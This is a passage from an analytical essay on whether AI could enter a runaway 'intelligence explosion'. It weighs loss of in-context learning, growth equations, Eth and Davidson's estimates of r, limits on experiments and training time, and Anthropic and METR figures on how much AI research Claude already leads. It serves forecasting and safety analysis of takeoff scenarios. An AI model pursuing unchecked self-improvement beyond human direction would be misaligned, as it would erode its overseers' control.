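Pope's argument is about training, but model instances also learn while people use them, and most of that learning disappears. Kulveit's demonstration is to explain something new to GPT-4, open a new chat window, and check whether the model has retained it. This closely resembles the waste in Pope's account of animals, where many learners start from the same inheritance and what each one learns is lost when it dies.

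In a summary posted in the comments on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, one reader argues that little is lost when models don't save what they learn in context. Training used vastly more computing than running the finished models, so even saving everything learned in context wouldn't create a much more powerful learning process. The reader qualified this with "at least currently", and it no longer holds. Futurum (2026), a market research firm, estimates that spending on inference, which means running finished models, overtook spending on training in 2025. It puts training at 41.4% of the total and inference at 58.6%. The estimate covers commercial AI platforms, and the split inside a large AI company may differ.

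Neither Pope nor Kulveit quantifies the loss, but these figures allow a rough estimate. Spending on inference is about 1.4 times spending on training. If a dollar of computing teaches a model as much in use as in training, and nothing that instances learn is currently saved, then saving all of it would make total learning 2.4 times as fast.

| | Humans, from Pope's figures | AI, from Futurum's current split | AI, from Futurum's 2030 projection |
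|---|---|---|---|
| Learning at risk of loss, per unit kept anyway | 1.26 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Speed-up from saving all of it | 1.26 billion times | 2.4 times | 3.5 times |
| Speed-up from saving one part in 10,000 | about 126,000 times | 1.00014 times | 1.00025 times |

Human ancestors were losing so much that saving a ten-thousandth of it transformed the species. An AI company that saved the same share of its own losses would gain about 0.014%. The company's loss is the same kind of waste that Pope describes, but on these assumptions it is tens of thousands of times smaller than his factor for culture.

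Spending is a crude measure of learning. Many instances do routine work and learn nothing, or learn what thousands of others have learned, which makes the true loss smaller. But models can also learn very quickly from their context. An instance will usually follow a rule after one explanation, whereas training the same rule into the weights may take many examples. For the loss to match Pope's 100,000, learning in use would have to be about 70,000 times as effective as training for the same money. That seems unlikely on average, but it could be true of particular lessons that are missing from the training data, such as how one company's software behaves.

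The potential loss is also growing. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the same amount of computing capacity can support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If agents still save the same share of what they learn, the amount of learning lost per chip has increased.

Counting updates is a poor way to measure waste in reinforcement learning, and this is a weakness of Pope's estimate as well. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before its answer is scored, and Cursor collects billions of tokens for each round of updates to Composer. That is close to Pope's ratio of brain updates to genetic ones. One reader asked whether very long chains of reasoning meet Pope's conditions for a sharp left turn. Another answered that training can use the content of the reasoning. When a thousand-step solution succeeds, training can make each step more likely next time,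 whereas natural selection cannot write a successful animal's memories into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps its weights from one attempt to the next, while a newborn animal has to start again.

### Who does the accumulating?

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety and the brain, has a stricter test for whether AI has taken the human step. AI would have to make progress as humans did, without an outside intelligence improving it. People 100,000 years ago had basically the same brains as we do, and their descendants went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them bigger brains or better lessons. AI models have improved because people keep making them larger and training them better.

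In *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, Byrnes says that this kind of progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones and accumulating them without limit. Publicly available models didn't combine all three to any significant degree when he wrote it in early 2025. A person who realises that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, but when a model notices the same mistake, the correction normally lasts only as long as the context.

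AI systems have since come much closer to passing Byrnes's test in mathematics. Models generate proofs, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and later instances can use the rest. People still decide when to train the next model and what to train it on, so even in mathematics the systems don't fully pass. In most other fields, they have no equivalent of Lean to check their work.

Saving everything wouldn't fix this. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes considers letting a model think about a question for a while and then training it on its conclusion. He expects this might work a little at first, but that the model would eventually train on its own mistakes, make more as a result, and get steadily worse. The skill files that models rewrote thirty times without feedback deteriorated in much the same way.

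Pope largely agrees about the difficulty. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he describes a cycle in which a model produces many answers, a judge picks the best, and the next model trains on those. The cycle works as long as the judge's scores reflect real quality. They always do in chess and formal proof, but in most fields they eventually stop doing so, and further rounds no longer help. Pope remarks that the world would look extremely different if there were an easy way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better. But people have accumulated knowledge without one, and Byrnes points out that human mathematicians invented mathematics from scratch without proof assistants.

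## Do the models predict a second runaway period?

In a runaway period, accumulated knowledge raises the rate of further accumulation, so growth keeps speeding up. AI systems copy perfectly and companies can run millions of them, but in the basic versions of the two threshold models, this isn't enough to start a runaway period. In both models, a population that crosses the threshold goes from losing knowledge to gaining it at a steady rate. Growth speeds up only if knowledge increases either the number of learners or the rate at which they innovate.

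### What perfect copying adds

In Lewis and Laland's simulation, the average gain per event is 1 − 2r₄, so cutting the loss rate r₄ from 0.4 to zero raises the gain from 0.2 traits to 1. Perfect copying would therefore make such a population accumulate knowledge five times as fast. This speedup can happen only once, because the loss rate can't go below zero. The gain rises linearly as losses fall, so there is no second threshold between 0.4 and zero.

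Even a factor of five is a high estimate, because it requires every event that would have been a loss to become an invention. If the creative processes stay at their old combined rate of 0.6, the gain per event only triples, from 0.2 to 0.6.

To turn growth per event into growth per year, you need to know how many events happen in a year. If the number is constant, the list of traits grows linearly. For one figure, Lewis and Laland assumed instead that events become more frequent as traits accumulate, because there are more traits to lose, combine or modify. They set the number of events per unit of time at a quarter of the number of traits, n. (They chose a quarter purely for illustration.) This gives

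dn/dt = (n/4) × g

where g is the average gain per event. If g stays positive, growth is exponential.

They used this timescale for the two sets of runs described earlier, one of which accelerated while the other levelled off. Once a population has all ten seed traits, it can gain more only through combination and modification, so g is roughly the combined rate of those two processes minus the loss rate.

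| | Runs that accelerated | Runs that levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| Novel invention | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Combination | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Modification | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| g at a loss rate of 0.4 | 0.1 (doubling every 28 time units) | −0.1 (no lasting growth) |
| g with no loss, other rates unchanged | 0.5 (doubling every 5.5 time units) | 0.3 (doubling every 9 time units) |

Without losses, both populations would accumulate traits exponentially. The one that had levelled off would cross the usual threshold, and the other, already past it, would accumulate traits five times as fast. Growth is exponential in both cases only because Lewis and Laland assumed that events become more frequent as traits accumulate.

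Growth would be even faster under the stronger assumption that every pair of traits is equally likely to produce something new. A population with n traits has about n²/2 possible pairs, so growth would be proportional to n², and the number of traits would become infinite in a finite time. But a thousand traits make nearly half a million pairs, most of them probably useless, and how fast knowledge grows then depends on how many combinations people have the time and equipment to test.

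### What if skill increases the population?

In Henrich's model, average skill changes by −α + β(0.577 + ln N) per generation, where N is the number of learners. If N is fixed, skill changes by the same amount every generation, so it grows linearly. If N grows for outside reasons, such as companies buying more chips, skill grows somewhat faster. Even if the number of independent learners grew exponentially, skill would grow only roughly with the square of time.

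Now suppose that skill determines the number of learners. Each extra unit of skill might multiply the number of people a society can feed, or the number of agents a company can afford, by the same factor. Then N = exp(kz), where z is skill and k is the strength of the effect, and

dz/dt = βkz + 0.577β − α

The more skill there is, the faster it grows, so above a certain level it grows exponentially. The number of learners grows even faster.

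For example, a skill with α = 7 and β = 1 has a critical population of 616 learners. If each unit of skill gained adds about 10% more learners, a population of 1,000 grows to about 22,000 after 20 generations, 10 million after 30 and nearly 6 billion after 35. A population of 500 shrinks to about 130 after 20 generations, because each loss of skill reduces the number of learners. The feedback doesn't change the threshold, but it makes the outcomes on either side much more extreme.

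With a weaker link between skill and population, such as N proportional to skill, growth is only slightly faster than linear, because doubling skill adds just 0.7β to the rate of progress.

### What if knowledge pays for more researchers?

Economists who study long-run growth often use an equation that includes both population and existing knowledge:

dA/dt = a × N^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, N is the number of researchers and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if the easy discoveries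 are running out.

Suppose that the number of researchers is proportional to the stock of knowledge. Then A can replace N in the equation, and

dA/dt is proportional to A^(λ + φ)

If λ + φ is less than 1, each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the last. If the sum equals 1, growth is exponential. If it is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is eventually faster than any exponential. With λ + φ = 1.5 and growth that starts at 10% a year, knowledge would become infinite after 20 years. That can't actually happen, so some limit that the equation leaves out would slow growth before then.

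For most of human history, better farming supported more people, who could then have more ideas. That link weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because better software lets the same chips run more agents.

### The software feedback loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this possibility by asking what would happen if AI systems could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. Progress would then have to come from software, by which they mean algorithms, training methods, data and the programs built around a model. They estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number of copies would rise to many millions within a few years.

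They explain the feedback with a simple example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. The next doubling is harder and might need six papers, which take the two researchers three months. The hardware can then run four researchers, and if the doubling after that needs 18 papers, it takes them four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

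If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Discoveries still get harder, but the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. In this example, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

Eth and Davidson summarise the balance in one number, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A capability improvement counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. In the growth equation, r is λ/(1 − φ), so r is greater than 1 exactly when λ + φ is greater than 1. Without duplicated work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

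| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 13-fold improvement after a year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 46-fold after a year |
| 1 | the same | about 4,100-fold after a year |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | infinite after 4.8 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | infinite after 2.7 months |

Duplicated work would make all these results less extreme, except at r = 1. Even without a runaway, progress could be fast for a while. At r = 0.7, according to Eth and Davidson, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. They very roughly compare this with the yearly improvement in AI when they were writing, which also relied on more and better hardware.

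### Is r greater than 1?

Researchers can estimate r from past human research. One analysis of algorithms in general put the median improvement in efficiency on problems with large datasets at 28% a year. The number of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson warn against taking this figure too seriously, since the number of American programmers is a poor measure of the effort put into improving algorithms.

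They also cite more careful estimates by Epoch AI for five specific fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant field, because it uses neural networks and the estimate concerns computing rather than data. To measure research effort, Epoch AI counted people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. The 90% range for r was 0.8 to 2.4, so even in this field r could be below 1. The estimate is also for the cost of training a model, but the feedback loop depends partly on the cost of running one. Eth and Davidson think the two costs fall at similar rates.

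Eth and Davidson then adjust r upwards. Methods such as fine-tuning a finished model or giving it better tools add to the gains from better training algorithms and might double r. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Together, these adjustments would raise the estimate for image recognition to 5.6, but Eth and Davidson settle on a range of about 1 to 4. They then halve this range to 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. They give a 30–60% chance that software progress would keep speeding up, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research, hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

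The odds are close to even, and the estimates can hardly support a firmer conclusion, because the range from 0.5 to 2 is centred on 1 on a logarithmic scale and both upward adjustments are guesses.

These estimates describe people, and AI researchers may duplicate more of each other's work. If human researchers have λ = 1 and r = 1.4, then 1 − φ is about 0.71. If copies of one model produced such similar ideas that their λ was only 0.7, their r would be 0.98, just too low for growth to speed up. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to duplicate less work than people do, because they can coordinate by sharing databases and copying themselves. Sharing prevents agents from repeating finished work but doesn't make their ideas more varied.

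r must also fall eventually, because a given set of chips can do only so much. Eth and Davidson think this limit may be far away. By their estimate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs were already approaching 10²⁶ in early 2025. Matching the brain's efficiency would thus make training nearly 100 times cheaper, which is between six and seven doublings. The brain need not be the limit, though, and later models will use more computing, which leaves more room for improvement.

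### Would experiments hold AI research back?

All of these estimates come from periods when computing power was growing quickly. Researchers could run more and larger experiments every year, so some of the progress credited to their ideas may have come from the hardware. If hardware stayed fixed, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

A simple extension of the growth equation shows how much this matters. Suppose that research depends on both labour and experiments, and that doubling both doubles the rate of progress. Let c be the weight of experiments, so that the rate is proportional to labour^(1 − c) × experiments^c. If better software increases the amount of labour but the number of experiments stays the same, growth speeds up only if

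r × (1 − c) > 1

Experiments can have a weight of at most 0.29 when r = 1.4 and 0.67 when r = 3.

But better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If the same chips can run twice as many agents and twice as many useful experiments, the condition is again r > 1. Eth and Davidson give the example of an algorithm that would let anyone train a GPT-3-sized model on a laptop. They also expect AI researchers to get more out of each experiment by catching bugs beforehand, stopping runs as soon as the result is clear and analysing the results more thoroughly. Small experiments can also replace some large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

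These replies are weaker if useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. Eth and Davidson note that once the leading model is a future "GPT-12", an experiment on a GPT-3-sized model may reveal little, and researchers may need to train something closer to a "GPT-10". If training took less compute, researchers would then run larger experiments rather than more of them. Past researchers also had a new scale of computing to explore every few years, each with its own easy discoveries, but that supply would end if hardware were fixed.

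More recent estimates disagree about the size of this effect. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author guesses that researchers would have to work about 5 times faster to double the overall pace of AI progress, and cites a model by the AI Futures Project that suggests around 8 times. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, which the author interprets as about 40 times and strongly doubts.

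In the equation above, these figures correspond to weights for labour of 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. If the number of useful experiments stayed fixed, r would have to exceed 2.3, 3.0 or 5.3, respectively, for growth to speed up. Eth and Davidson's range for r before they allowed for fixed hardware was 1 to 4, which includes the first two values but not the third. The comparison is rough, because overall progress also includes gains from new chips, and making each researcher faster is not the same as adding more researchers. Still, someone who accepts all of Eth and Davidson's evidence about r could reasonably reject a runaway solely because of the limit on experiments.

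Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's view that if models could fully improve themselves, the pace of progress would depend almost entirely on available computing power. The Decoder also describes a less dramatic scenario in which shortages of chips or energy slow progress, though Anthropic considers this unlikely.

### Would training take too long?

Better software doesn't immediately produce a better model, because the largest training runs take months. If every round of improvement needed a new run of the same length, doubling times couldn't keep getting shorter.

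Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. Suppose that training becomes 30 times as efficient. They could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing for the new model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes a fraction k as long as the one before, then the total time for any number of runs is at most

2/(1 − k) months

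This is 8 months for k = 0.75 and 20 months for k = 0.9. Faster training uses up some of the gains that would otherwise make models more capable, so r has to stay above 1 even without those gains. Davidson estimated that training time would make the period between full automation and vastly superhuman AI about 1 to 3 times as long. Fine-tuning, better tools or direct edits to the weights could also improve models between long training runs.

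On this evidence, training time would probably delay a runaway more than prevent one, whereas a shortage of useful experiments could prevent it.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

Eth and Davidson's scenario starts when AI can do all the research, and AI companies have not reached that point. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how close they are. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

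IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people only supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of it was fully autonomous.

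Models are rating their own contribution, so the 26% may be too high or too low. It measures the share of the work that AI led, while r compares growth in software with growth in research effort, so even an accurate figure would not be an estimate of r. If the total research effort so far doubled in a year and software doubled three times, r would be 3, whether AI led 1% of the work or 90%. To calculate r, Anthropic would need to measure both kinds of growth over the same period.

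The share doesn't measure the speed of research either. If Claude completed 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Collaboration on other tasks would add to this, but slow human steps would still limit the total. According to The Decoder, human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog also objected that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. Researchers might have Claude run many tests that nobody would have bothered with before, which would raise its share without adding much to progress.

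Direct estimates of speed are more informative. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. AI is therefore speeding up AI progress, but we can't tell from this estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to produce a runaway period. A speed-up of this size could level off if each improvement in AI adds less to the speed of research than the one before.

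Outsiders have little to check these figures against. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, examined non-public data from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it showed overall. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

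Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. You would expect a single speed-up like this from a better training method, whereas a runaway would produce one acceleration after another. The speed-up also came well before AI led much research.

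*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion or rule one out in advance. The growth equations help explain why. If software takes one month to double for the first time, it improves about eightfold in the first three and a quarter months at r = 0.9 and about elevenfold at r = 1.1. These would be hard to tell apart using a noisy index, although only r = 1.1 leads to a runaway.

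### Could AI run out of problems?

Eth and Davidson assume that researchers can always recognise and use better software. But a technology is useful only if it solves a problem that somebody has. An AI system that kept improving at a fixed set of tests would eventually get full marks and have no room left to improve.

Winters and Charbonneau include this limit in their model. They represent a society's technology as one string of ones and zeros, and its needs, problems and goals as another. The better the two strings match, the more effective the technology. Longer strings stand for more complex technology and more complex problems. Each generation, the society earns resources equal to

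C_S × E − C_T × (1 − E)

where C_S is the length of the problem string, C_T is the length of the technology string, and E is how well they match, from 0 to 1. If both strings have 100 digits and E is 0.8, the society earns 80 − 20 = 60. If E is only 0.4, it loses 20. Societies start with a reserve of 100, and a run ends when a society has used this up and still isn't earning anything.

Each attempt to change a string uses resources and adds, removes or flips one digit. Under selection, a change persists only if it improves the match, while under chance any change persists. Winters and Charbonneau varied the strength of selection separately for technology and problems, and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination.

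About 98% of all runs ended because the society ran out of resources. When chance dominated, the two strings drifted apart and the society soon collapsed. When selection on both strings was very strong, societies survived longer, for about 3,060 generations on average. But most of them remained at simple technology that suited their simple problems, with strings averaging about 11 digits. Only a few moved beyond this stage, and one reached nearly 3,000 digits.

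Open-ended growth was most likely when selection was strong but chance still had a considerable effect. Chance kept introducing mismatches, and selection turned some of them into improvements. Because there are more ways to lengthen a string than to shorten it or change a digit, improvements tended to make both strings longer. Longer strings brought in more resources, which allowed more attempts, so in some runs growth accelerated until the strings reached the simulation's limit of 10,000 digits.

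This is the same feedback that Lewis and Laland introduced by letting events multiply with traits, except that here the extra events require resources. If the problem string stops growing, the society can never earn more than C_S, however good its technology becomes.

The 98% covers every combination of settings, including many in which societies adopt almost any change at random, so it is not a forecast for AI or for any real society. Winters and Charbonneau also assume that each digit added to the problem string raises potential resources by the same amount, and that societies never trade with or learn from each other. Their result that technology and problems have to develop together is more useful.

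AI seems less likely to run out of problems than to run out of chips. Users bring new problems every day, and AI research creates more, such as how to make a particular model cheaper to run. AI systems can also propose problems, but they need some way to tell which ones are worth solving. An AI system that chose problems to suit its existing abilities would resemble the societies that got stuck at 11 digits.

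Supplying good tests is already difficult. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems' scores on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of published research, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are expensive to create because a skilled person has to complete each one to establish how long it takes, which can mean a month of work for a single task.
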